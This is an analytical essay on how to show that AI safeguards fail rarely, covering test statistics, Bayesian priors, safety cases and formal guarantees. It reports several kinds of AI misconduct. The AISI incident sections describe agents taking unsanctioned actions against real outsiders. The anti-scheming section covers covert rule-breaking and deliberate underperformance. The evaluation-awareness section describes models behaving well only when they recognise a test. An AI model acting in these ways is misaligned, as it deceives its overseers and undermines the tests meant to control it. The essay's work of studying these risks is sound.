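Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tests takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 4.6 million, and 99.9% takes 6.9 million. If one failure occurs, testers can still claim a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, provided they run about 4.7 million tests in total. But a good system can easily fail this kind of test. One that fails once in a million tests on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure. To have a 74%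 chance, its failure rate must be a tenth of the limit.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face in use, and that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If developers patch the system after a failure, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, the count of tests starts again.

AI developers can accumulate test hours faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But hours of harmless work provide almost no evidence about control. In the earlier example, only one run in 100,000 contained a dangerous attempt, so developers would need about 300 billion ordinary runs to observe 3 million attempts. Testers therefore have to create dangerous situations on purpose, and the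 reliability of their results depends on how closely those situations match real ones.

### Two papers from 1993

Software engineers worked on this problem long before large language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The paper first covers black-box testing, in which testers feed the software inputs and check the outputs. On average, they would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten copies.

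Developers can instead fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each bug they fix, and extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By extending the curve, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. (This matches the rule-of-three figure only by coincidence.) For five other programs, they calculated that finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

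Another hope was that separate teams could write several versions of a program and have them vote, so that one version's mistake would do no harm. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

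Tests can't easily confirm that very reliable systems fail independently. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, testers who watched them for a century would most likely see no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and think the pair is about 1,000 times more reliable than it is. Someone could make the same mistake with two AI monitors by multiplying their failure rates because the monitors have never failed together in tests.

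Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are used slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day, compared with 1.14 million years for one that handles ten a second. Flight control software handles inputs too often to benefit, but some AI safeguards don't. The safeguard in the earlier example faced 10,000 dangerous attempts a year and could fail in at most one in a million. At one test per second, 3 million tests take 35 days. That would suit a switch that cuts off network access, but it would be much less suitable for a monitor that reads long records of an agent's work, because each test takes longer and somebody has to decide whether the monitor's verdict was right.

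Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean record. They had started on the question because some safety-critical systems were supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. Then

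P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a product's reliability before they test it. They may know how earlier products performed, or that the design is simple and the team experienced. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. They then use the test results to update those probabilities.

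An invented example shows how a prior can reduce the number of tests needed to support a low failure rate. Engineers are 90% sure that a safeguard has no flaw, and think that if it has one, it fails once in 10,000 attempts. Before testing, their expected failure rate is one in 100,000. After 30,000 clean tests, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected failure rate falls to about one in 1.8 million. The rule of three, which uses no prior, would require 3 million clean tests, 100 times as many, to support a claim of one in a million.

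But those tests are good evidence only against the flaw that the engineers had in mind. A different flaw that causes one failure in a million attempts has a 97% chance of causing no failures in 30,000 tests. The conclusion also depends on the 90%, which the engineers need some reason to believe other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours but tests for only 1,000, and who essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

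A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption looks especially doubtful for AI models, because developers release each new model largely to do what its predecessor couldn't.

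Some statisticians still prefer an explicit prior to a cautious bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that conservative upper 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and that it is better to be candid than conservative. Suppose a new safeguard passes all 300 of its tests, while an older one has failed 150 times in 30,000 tests. The upper bounds are 1% for the new one and just under 0.6% for the old one, so a manager who compares bounds keeps the old one. Yet if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 78% chance that the new safeguard is better. To choose between two safeguards, the manager should use the whole probability distribution for each failure rate. The bound still seems the better guide when deciding whether a system that could cause a catastrophe is safe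 enough to run, because an overconfident prior could be fatal.

A strong prior is hard to justify for AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that engineers in critical industries support their tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI at present, because its behaviour comes from training and developers can't follow its inner workings in detail.

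Regulators can respond by capping the reliability that anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose AI had a similar cap and a catastrophe limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer could then rely on control only if no more than one catastrophe a year would occur without it, far fewer than the 100 in the earlier example.

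### Ten runs out of 122

Tests that produce failures are easier to interpret, but the failure rate can still be quite uncertain. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. Ten runs (8.2%) included unsanctioned actions, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. So even for the same mixture of models and tasks, the underlying rate could plausibly be about half the observed rate or nearly twice as high.

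The models behind this average also differed widely. AISI catalogued 17 of the 19 actions in nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

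If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline failure rate might have been about 21%. The five other models had no failures, but they had too few runs to rule out much. Even if all 122 runs had finished without a failure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. According to AISI, one agent left accounts and material that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

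The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower than these figures. AISI ran the tests with live internet access and without the developers' cyber filters, a configuration that ordinary customers can't get, and few customers set tasks like these. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. We can't calculate the ordinary rate from the 122 runs, because the experiment didn't measure how much the filters or the faulty prompts mattered. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the challenge, changing one condition at a time. With only the prompts corrected, it would need about 300 runs without an incident to show a rate below 1%.

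### A thirtyfold improvement

Training can greatly reduce bad behaviour and still leave it far too common to meet a strict limit. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. As a stand-in, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, and tested it on 26 evaluations unlike its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, or roughly 1 in 250.

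This is a very good result for one training method, but 1 in 250 is still 4,000 times as high as one in a million. Getting below one in a million would take three more thirtyfold improvements, since two more would only bring the rate down to 1 in 225,000. In 100,000 situations like those in the tests, the training would reduce the expected number of covert actions from 13,000 to 400. That reduction would be a huge benefit if each action wasted an hour of a customer's work, but far too small if any one of them could release a pathogen.

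Later improvements are also harder to make and to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Engineers first find the faults that show up most often, so each later fix reduces the failure rate less. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. We don't know whether bad behaviour in AI models follows the same pattern, since one change in training can affect many behaviours at once. Even if it doesn't, confirming a lower failure rate takes more tests. Testers need about 22,500 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 7,500, and 675,000 to show one below 1 in 225,000.

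The researchers designed the tests to tempt the model into covert actions, so the 0.4% isn't a deployment rate either, and most of those actions would not be catastrophic in real life. Another set of tests could give a very different number. Li and colleagues, for example, measured forbidden behaviour in a later OpenAI model and got 63%. The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things in different systems, but a developer could hardly quote the low figure as the general rate at which its models misbehave.

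### When the model recognises the test

All of the statistics so far assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is true of a valve, which can't detect whether it is being inspected, but it may not be true of language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The anti-scheming study found evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that somebody might be testing their alignment. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened that awareness and more common when they weakened it. OpenAI and Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that some of the thirtyfold improvement came from models recognising the tests.

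A simple model shows how badly this can distort a test. Let q be the failure rate in real dangerous situations, and r the share of tests that the model recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

observed failure rate = (1 − r) × q

If a model fails in one real situation in 1,000 but behaves well in the 99.9% of tests it recognises, it will fail about one test in a million. The developer would think it met a limit of one in a million when its real failure rate was 1,000 times higher. If r is the share of tests the model recognises, the upper bound on its real failure rate after n clean tests becomes 3 / (n × (1 − r)). With r at 99%, 3 million clean tests support an upper bound of only 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, clean tests provide no upper bound on its real failure rate.

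Nobody knows r for current models. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured the ability directly by giving models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asking which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. These scores don't give a value for r, because a model that sorts transcripts when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not behave differently as a result.

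By early 2026 the problem was affecting assessments of new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research saw no glaring misalignment in preliminary tests, but that the model very often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Running more tests of the same kind would not make such a clean result informative.

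One possible remedy is to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that the ordinary test results were too favourable. The method can't fully correct those results, because researchers don't know whether they have suppressed all of the awareness or changed something else as well.

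An agent may also mistake a real situation for an exercise and do things that it would otherwise avoid. AISI says that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture, and that it can't yet be certain when its agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. If they thought the people they targeted were invented, the 8.2% could overstate how willing they are to harm people they know are real, but this isn't very reassuring because the people they targeted were in fact real.

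### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since nobody can run enough tests, some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of a failure without seeing one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out one such programme and uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector, checks each suggestion. The aim is to estimate how likely the assistant is to set off the detector on inputs from a specified source, such as a team trying to make the assistant fail, even if that team never succeeds.

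The estimate would come from the structure of the network. Suppose the detector reacts only if 20 internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives one in 10^40, even though no researcher has seen even two or three of the conditions coincide. But this assumes that the conditions are independent. If one cause brings on all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100. Like engineers who rely on several safeguards, the researchers have to show that there is no common cause, and they can't do that by observing joint failures.

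The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of catastrophe by working through the network one layer at a time. Researchers would describe the inputs with a probability distribution, calculate approximately how each layer changes it, and take the estimate from the final distribution. The simplest version describes every layer's activity with a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, that has the same averages and correlations. This is inexact because most layers' outputs aren't Gaussian. A more elaborate version represents the activity as a sum of independent features, but the fitting procedure favours features that explain typical behaviour and may ignore one that matters only in a catastrophe. Researchers don't yet know how to fix this, or how to build a detector that catches every catastrophe and still lets a useful assistant work.

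The approach might expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Those mistakes may be too rare for testers to find, but they would still make its probability of catastrophe much higher than a harmless model's, because a harmless model is very unlikely to take a complex catastrophic action by accident. Alignment Research Center points out that even a rough estimate of this probability could then be enough to distinguish the two.

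So far the method has not beaten an older one, importance sampling, in which researchers choose inputs that are likely to cause the rare event and then correct the estimate for that choice. If one input in 10,000 mentions a certain chemical, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100 of those, the overall rate from that source is one in a million. Researchers can estimate that rate with a few thousand tests on inputs that mention the chemical. But the estimate leaves out any failures caused by a phrase that nobody has thought to test.

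Wu and Hilton (2024) compared both approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often very small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular token on random inputs. The true probabilities lay between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find them, Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than four billion inputs, but they limited the methods being tested to about 65,000. Importance sampling did best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity was less accurate, but still better than counting how often the token appeared, which usually gives zero for such rare events.

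The study shows that researchers can estimate some probabilities far too small to measure by direct testing, but this is still a long way from a safety test for an agent. A catastrophe may consist of many actions that each look harmless, which makes it harder to recognise than a single token. Researchers also can't check an estimate for a large model against four billion long agent runs. In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center said it aimed to produce estimates from a network's structure that are as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. That goal is more basic than certifying a frontier model, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

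*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extrapolates from the worst results of a small test to a much larger number of uses. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour. In a small test, all the probabilities may be tiny. With more queries, somebody will eventually send one with a higher probability, and the method predicts how much higher.

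The researchers take the queries with the highest probabilities and apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. They found that if p is the highest probability among n queries, then −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. This means that −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant percentage for every tenfold increase in queries. In the invented figures below, the most harmful of 1,000 queries works once in a million tries, and −ln p shrinks by 20% with each tenfold increase.

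| Number of queries | Success rate of the most harmful query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,200 |

The researchers tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to make them. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model that looked safe in a trial will fail after release. It may not be accurate enough to show that a model meets a strict limit, because a tenfold error can put the model on the wrong side of the limit, and about one forecast in seven was off by more than that.

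The method also works only if real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Criminals who share tricks will find harmful queries faster than the line predicts, and a new kind of user could send queries that follow a different line. The assumption fails most badly when a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, because even the worst test results then come from situations in which it was behaving well.

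### Near misses and incident counts

Nuclear engineers also estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, using event trees and fault trees to combine data on events that have occurred. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar method for AI. Analysts would estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe and revise the estimates as red-team exercises and incidents provide new data.

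Near misses are especially informative because most of the steps toward a failure have already occurred. If agents get past every safeguard except human review 20 times a year, and reviewers miss one such case in 100, a complete failure will occur once every five years on average. Analysts can count the near misses within months, and can measure the reviewers' error rate by planting test cases among the cases they review. The test cases have to be realistic, because the cases that get past the other safeguards may also be the hardest for people to spot.

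AISI's incident was a near miss in this sense. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its ten runs are therefore more worrying than ten runs in which automatic controls blocked the agent at the first step, even though the count and the harm would be the same.

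Changes in near misses can also give early warning of catastrophe. Nobody would notice the yearly risk of catastrophe doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 just because no catastrophe had happened, but a rise in near misses from 50 to 100 a year would be obvious by the end of the year. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend near-miss detection for systems that are too important to fail, so that people can impose effective controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage. Near-miss detection works only if catastrophes happen in the same way as the near misses. An agent that waits to act until it is sure to succeed might produce no near misses.

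Counts of public incidents are weaker evidence, because they depend on who is looking and who reports. Drug regulators have long had this problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. It recommends the rule of three instead, although this can make a side effect that never appeared in a trial look more common than it is. Counts of AI incidents also don't show how much the agents were used. If companies disclose 20 incidents one year and 40 the next, agents may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or companies may have started to search their records. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed, so a clean record from before July 2026 may mean only that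 nobody had checked.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many incidents they missed. AISI reviewed its runs with both automated scanning and expert reading. If scanning in a different investigation finds eight incidents and readers independently find six, including four that the scanner also found, then the readers caught half of the scanner's incidents. They probably caught about half of all incidents, so the total is about 12, of which investigators have seen ten. This estimate will be too low if well-hidden actions tend to escape both methods.

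## Safety cases, proofs and the chance that the argument is wrong

Test results and incident counts don't show that a system is safe until somebody explains how they bear on the harm in question. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

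### A worked example

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to run the pump that adds lye to drinking water, which makes the water less acidic. Too much lye would burn anyone who drank it. The company claims that the chance of the agent causing a mass poisoning is below 1 in 10,000 a year. It supports the claim with three sub-claims, using invented figures:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
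| The agent orders a dangerous dose at most ten times a year | It did so four times in a one-year trial in which a person approved every order |
| A separate limiter lets through at most 1 in 10,000 of those orders | It blocked all 30,000 dangerous orders in a test |
| Operators fail to stop the poisoned water at most once in 100 times | They stopped it in all 300 unannounced drills |

Multiplying the three figures gives 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit. Each sub-claim holds with at least 95% confidence (the last two by the rule of three), so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

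The multiplication assumes that the limiter and the operators don't fail for the same reason. If both depend on one sensor, and a fifth of the limiter's failures also blind the operators, the risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit. The argument also assumes that every order goes through the limiter. If the agent can reach the pump through a maintenance port, it can bypass the limiter, and the 30,000 tests don't cover that risk.

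### From one agent to the whole system

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for building such an argument about catastrophic risks from AI. The developer first defines the macrosystem, which consists of every copy of the AI, the supporting software and the people who operate it. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the server. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights. Fourth, it divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it. It then estimates the chance that each subsystem could cause a catastrophe without meaningful help from the others. Finally, it looks for ways several subsystems could cause one together.

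A company can easily get the risk of the whole system wrong even if it has assessed every part correctly. If the water company runs its agent at 50 plants, and each adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 2,000, or five times the limit.

That total covers only plants that fail on their own. One agent might order a dangerous dose while another, which schedules repairs, has taken the alarm out of service. Neither action alone would poison anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute accidents such as Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at least partly to unexpected interactions among components that were working correctly. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and a million copies of a model form about 500 billion, so developers have to analyse kinds of interaction instead of individual pairs, and they have to think of the right kinds. OpenAI's evaluators expected the agents in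 the July 2026 tests to work alone, but the agents collaborated in a way that assessing each one separately would have missed.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. The first is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. The second is that the control measures around it prevent it from causing one. The third is that even if the system could cause one, it reliably behaves as people intend. The fourth is that AI advisers that have proved trustworthy judge it safe when people no longer can. The water company relies mostly on the second argument.

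Clymer and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, developers will move from arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe towards deferring to AI advisers, which means relying on claims that are harder to check. Testers can show inability by training a model on a dangerous task and seeing whether it still fails. Showing that a model reliably behaves well is harder because they have to rule out that it is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, which will probably require fundamental research advances. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

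They give 0.1% per deployment window, the period an approval covers, as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The length of the window matters as much as the percentage, because ten consecutive one-year approvals, each at the limit, add up to a risk of about 1%. They also want lower limits for more severe outcomes, and auditors who keep checking the argument and can revoke the approval if new evidence invalidates that argument.

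### What AI safety cases have left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in such industries start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have instead concentrated on whether to deploy a finished model.

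Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace. An aircraft is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step among many. In the water example, a company that considered safety from the start might have bought a lye tank too small to poison anyone. It would then have needed neither the limiter nor the drills to prevent a mass poisoning.

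Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage. If so, developers might ignore a fault in today's models that could cause a catastrophe in a more capable one.

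Some AI safety cases also lack an argument. Feakins and colleagues found one that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but didn't explain how the evidence supported the claim. If a model fails to break into 50 test servers, someone still has to argue that real servers are no easier to attack.

Their objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a case that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. But an AI developer writes its own safety case, chooses the evidence and profits from approval, so evaluators need someone with the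 time and motive to find the gaps, whatever they call the resulting document.

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues propose tools that safety engineers already use. Developers would log every hazard and what they have done about it. They would try to eliminate each hazard and, if they couldn't, make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, using the ALARP rule to judge whether reducing it further would cost too much. Industry bodies could set standards similar to safety integrity levels. In their own example, Feakins and colleagues start from the claim that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, and support the claim with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

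These tools should make it harder to produce what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutinizing it. But they don't determine how small the residual risk has to be. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer may accept whatever scheming remains after the anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the remaining covert actions could do.

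### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI had a safety case for the training run in which an agent reached the live internet on September 20, 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

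The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different staff member then writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

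The guidelines meet part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because they apply during development and include a plan for when the argument fails. The dissent report also resembles a risk case, although a colleague may find it harder than an outsider to oppose an expensive training run. The three vetoes are useful, but they aren't independent checks, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. If each reviewer missed a fatal flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher. The dissenter's assessment would also have more influence if OpenAI had said how much risk is too much.

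The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company has since introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains broader access. This order makes sense, but the argument for releasing a model then depends more heavily on alignment, which is harder to test than a sandbox.

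### Quantitative guarantees

The water company could try to prove that no order can be dangerous, instead of testing the limiter 30,000 times. Suppose lye is dangerous above 0.1 grams per litre, the pump can physically add at most 500 grams a minute, and at least 10,000 litres of water flow past it each minute. The concentration then can't exceed 500 / 10,000, or 0.05 grams per litre. Unlike any number of tests, this proof covers every order the agent could send, even if the agent is trying to poison the town.

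*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide quantitative guarantees of this kind for AI. A guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, as the relation between pump, flow and concentration does here. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as concentrations below 0.1 grams per litre. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a proof that other people can audit. When a complete proof is impossible, the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally decide how much risk the specification allows.

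Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system as well as testing it, though AI developers still lack a comparable theory.

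The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If the flow drops to 4,000 litres a minute at night, the same pump exceeds the limit, at 0.125 grams per litre, even though the proof contains no mathematical mistake. The specification can also be incomplete. An agent could keep the lye below the limit by shutting off the water, perhaps while firefighters need it. The company can add a rule about water pressure, but it may have overlooked something else.

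Both problems are much worse for a general-purpose agent, because its world model would have to include people. An agent that can only send email could cause harm by persuading an engineer to change a setting, and nobody has equations that predict whether the engineer will agree. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. They cite theoretical proposals for both, however, and note that it can be easier to define them for a particular setting.

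Their reply to uncertainty is to err on the side of caution. The water company could base its proof on the lowest flow that is physically possible, or require the proof to hold under several world models or specifications. A pump limited to 300 grams a minute would be safe even at 4,000 litres, but it might be too weak for the daytime flow. Such caution could make an agent that sends email useless, because if the world model has to allow for everything a reader might do, the verifier could approve hardly any messages.

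Errors in the world model are also more dangerous when the agent is capable. As with other safeguards, an agent that looks for gaps may find the rare harmful plan that the verifier wrongly approves.

Later assessments have been cautious. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Formal methods use mathematics to prove properties of software. Feakins and colleagues expect these methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that they are practical even for more modest programs.

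Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround the AI with simpler systems, called guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the strictest version, engineers don't assume that the AI will behave well. The limit on the lye pump is one such guard, and the proof covers the pump, not the agent. This works well when every dangerous action has to pass through a simple device. But a guard that has to recognise a pedestrian or a manipulative email would itself need AI, and engineers would need some other reason to trust it.

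### Correcting for a flawed argument

Even a careful proof or safety case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility in an estimate of risk. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

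P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer's analysts put that at one in a billion. If there is a 0.1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what the analysts claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in their argument. If they improved the design enough to claim one in a trillion, the total risk would still be about one in 100,000.

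| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Risk when the analysts claim one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |

Ord and colleagues use 0.1% for both inputs in their example and get just over one in a million. The same correction applies to a claim that catastrophe is impossible. A proof sets P(X | A) to zero, but the second term remains.

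The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in spoken remarks, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below one in 10^40. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. The risk would be about one in a trillion. That is still very reassuring, but it comes from the two guesses about a flaw, and the physicist's figure has almost no effect on it.

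The correction can matter for less extreme claims too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the water company's agent can reach the pump through the maintenance port. If it can, up to ten dangerous orders a year would bypass the limiter, and operators would miss 1 in 100 of them, so the yearly chance of a poisoning would be about 10%. This 1% chance therefore adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times what the company calculated and ten times its limit.

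### How often arguments fail, and what helps

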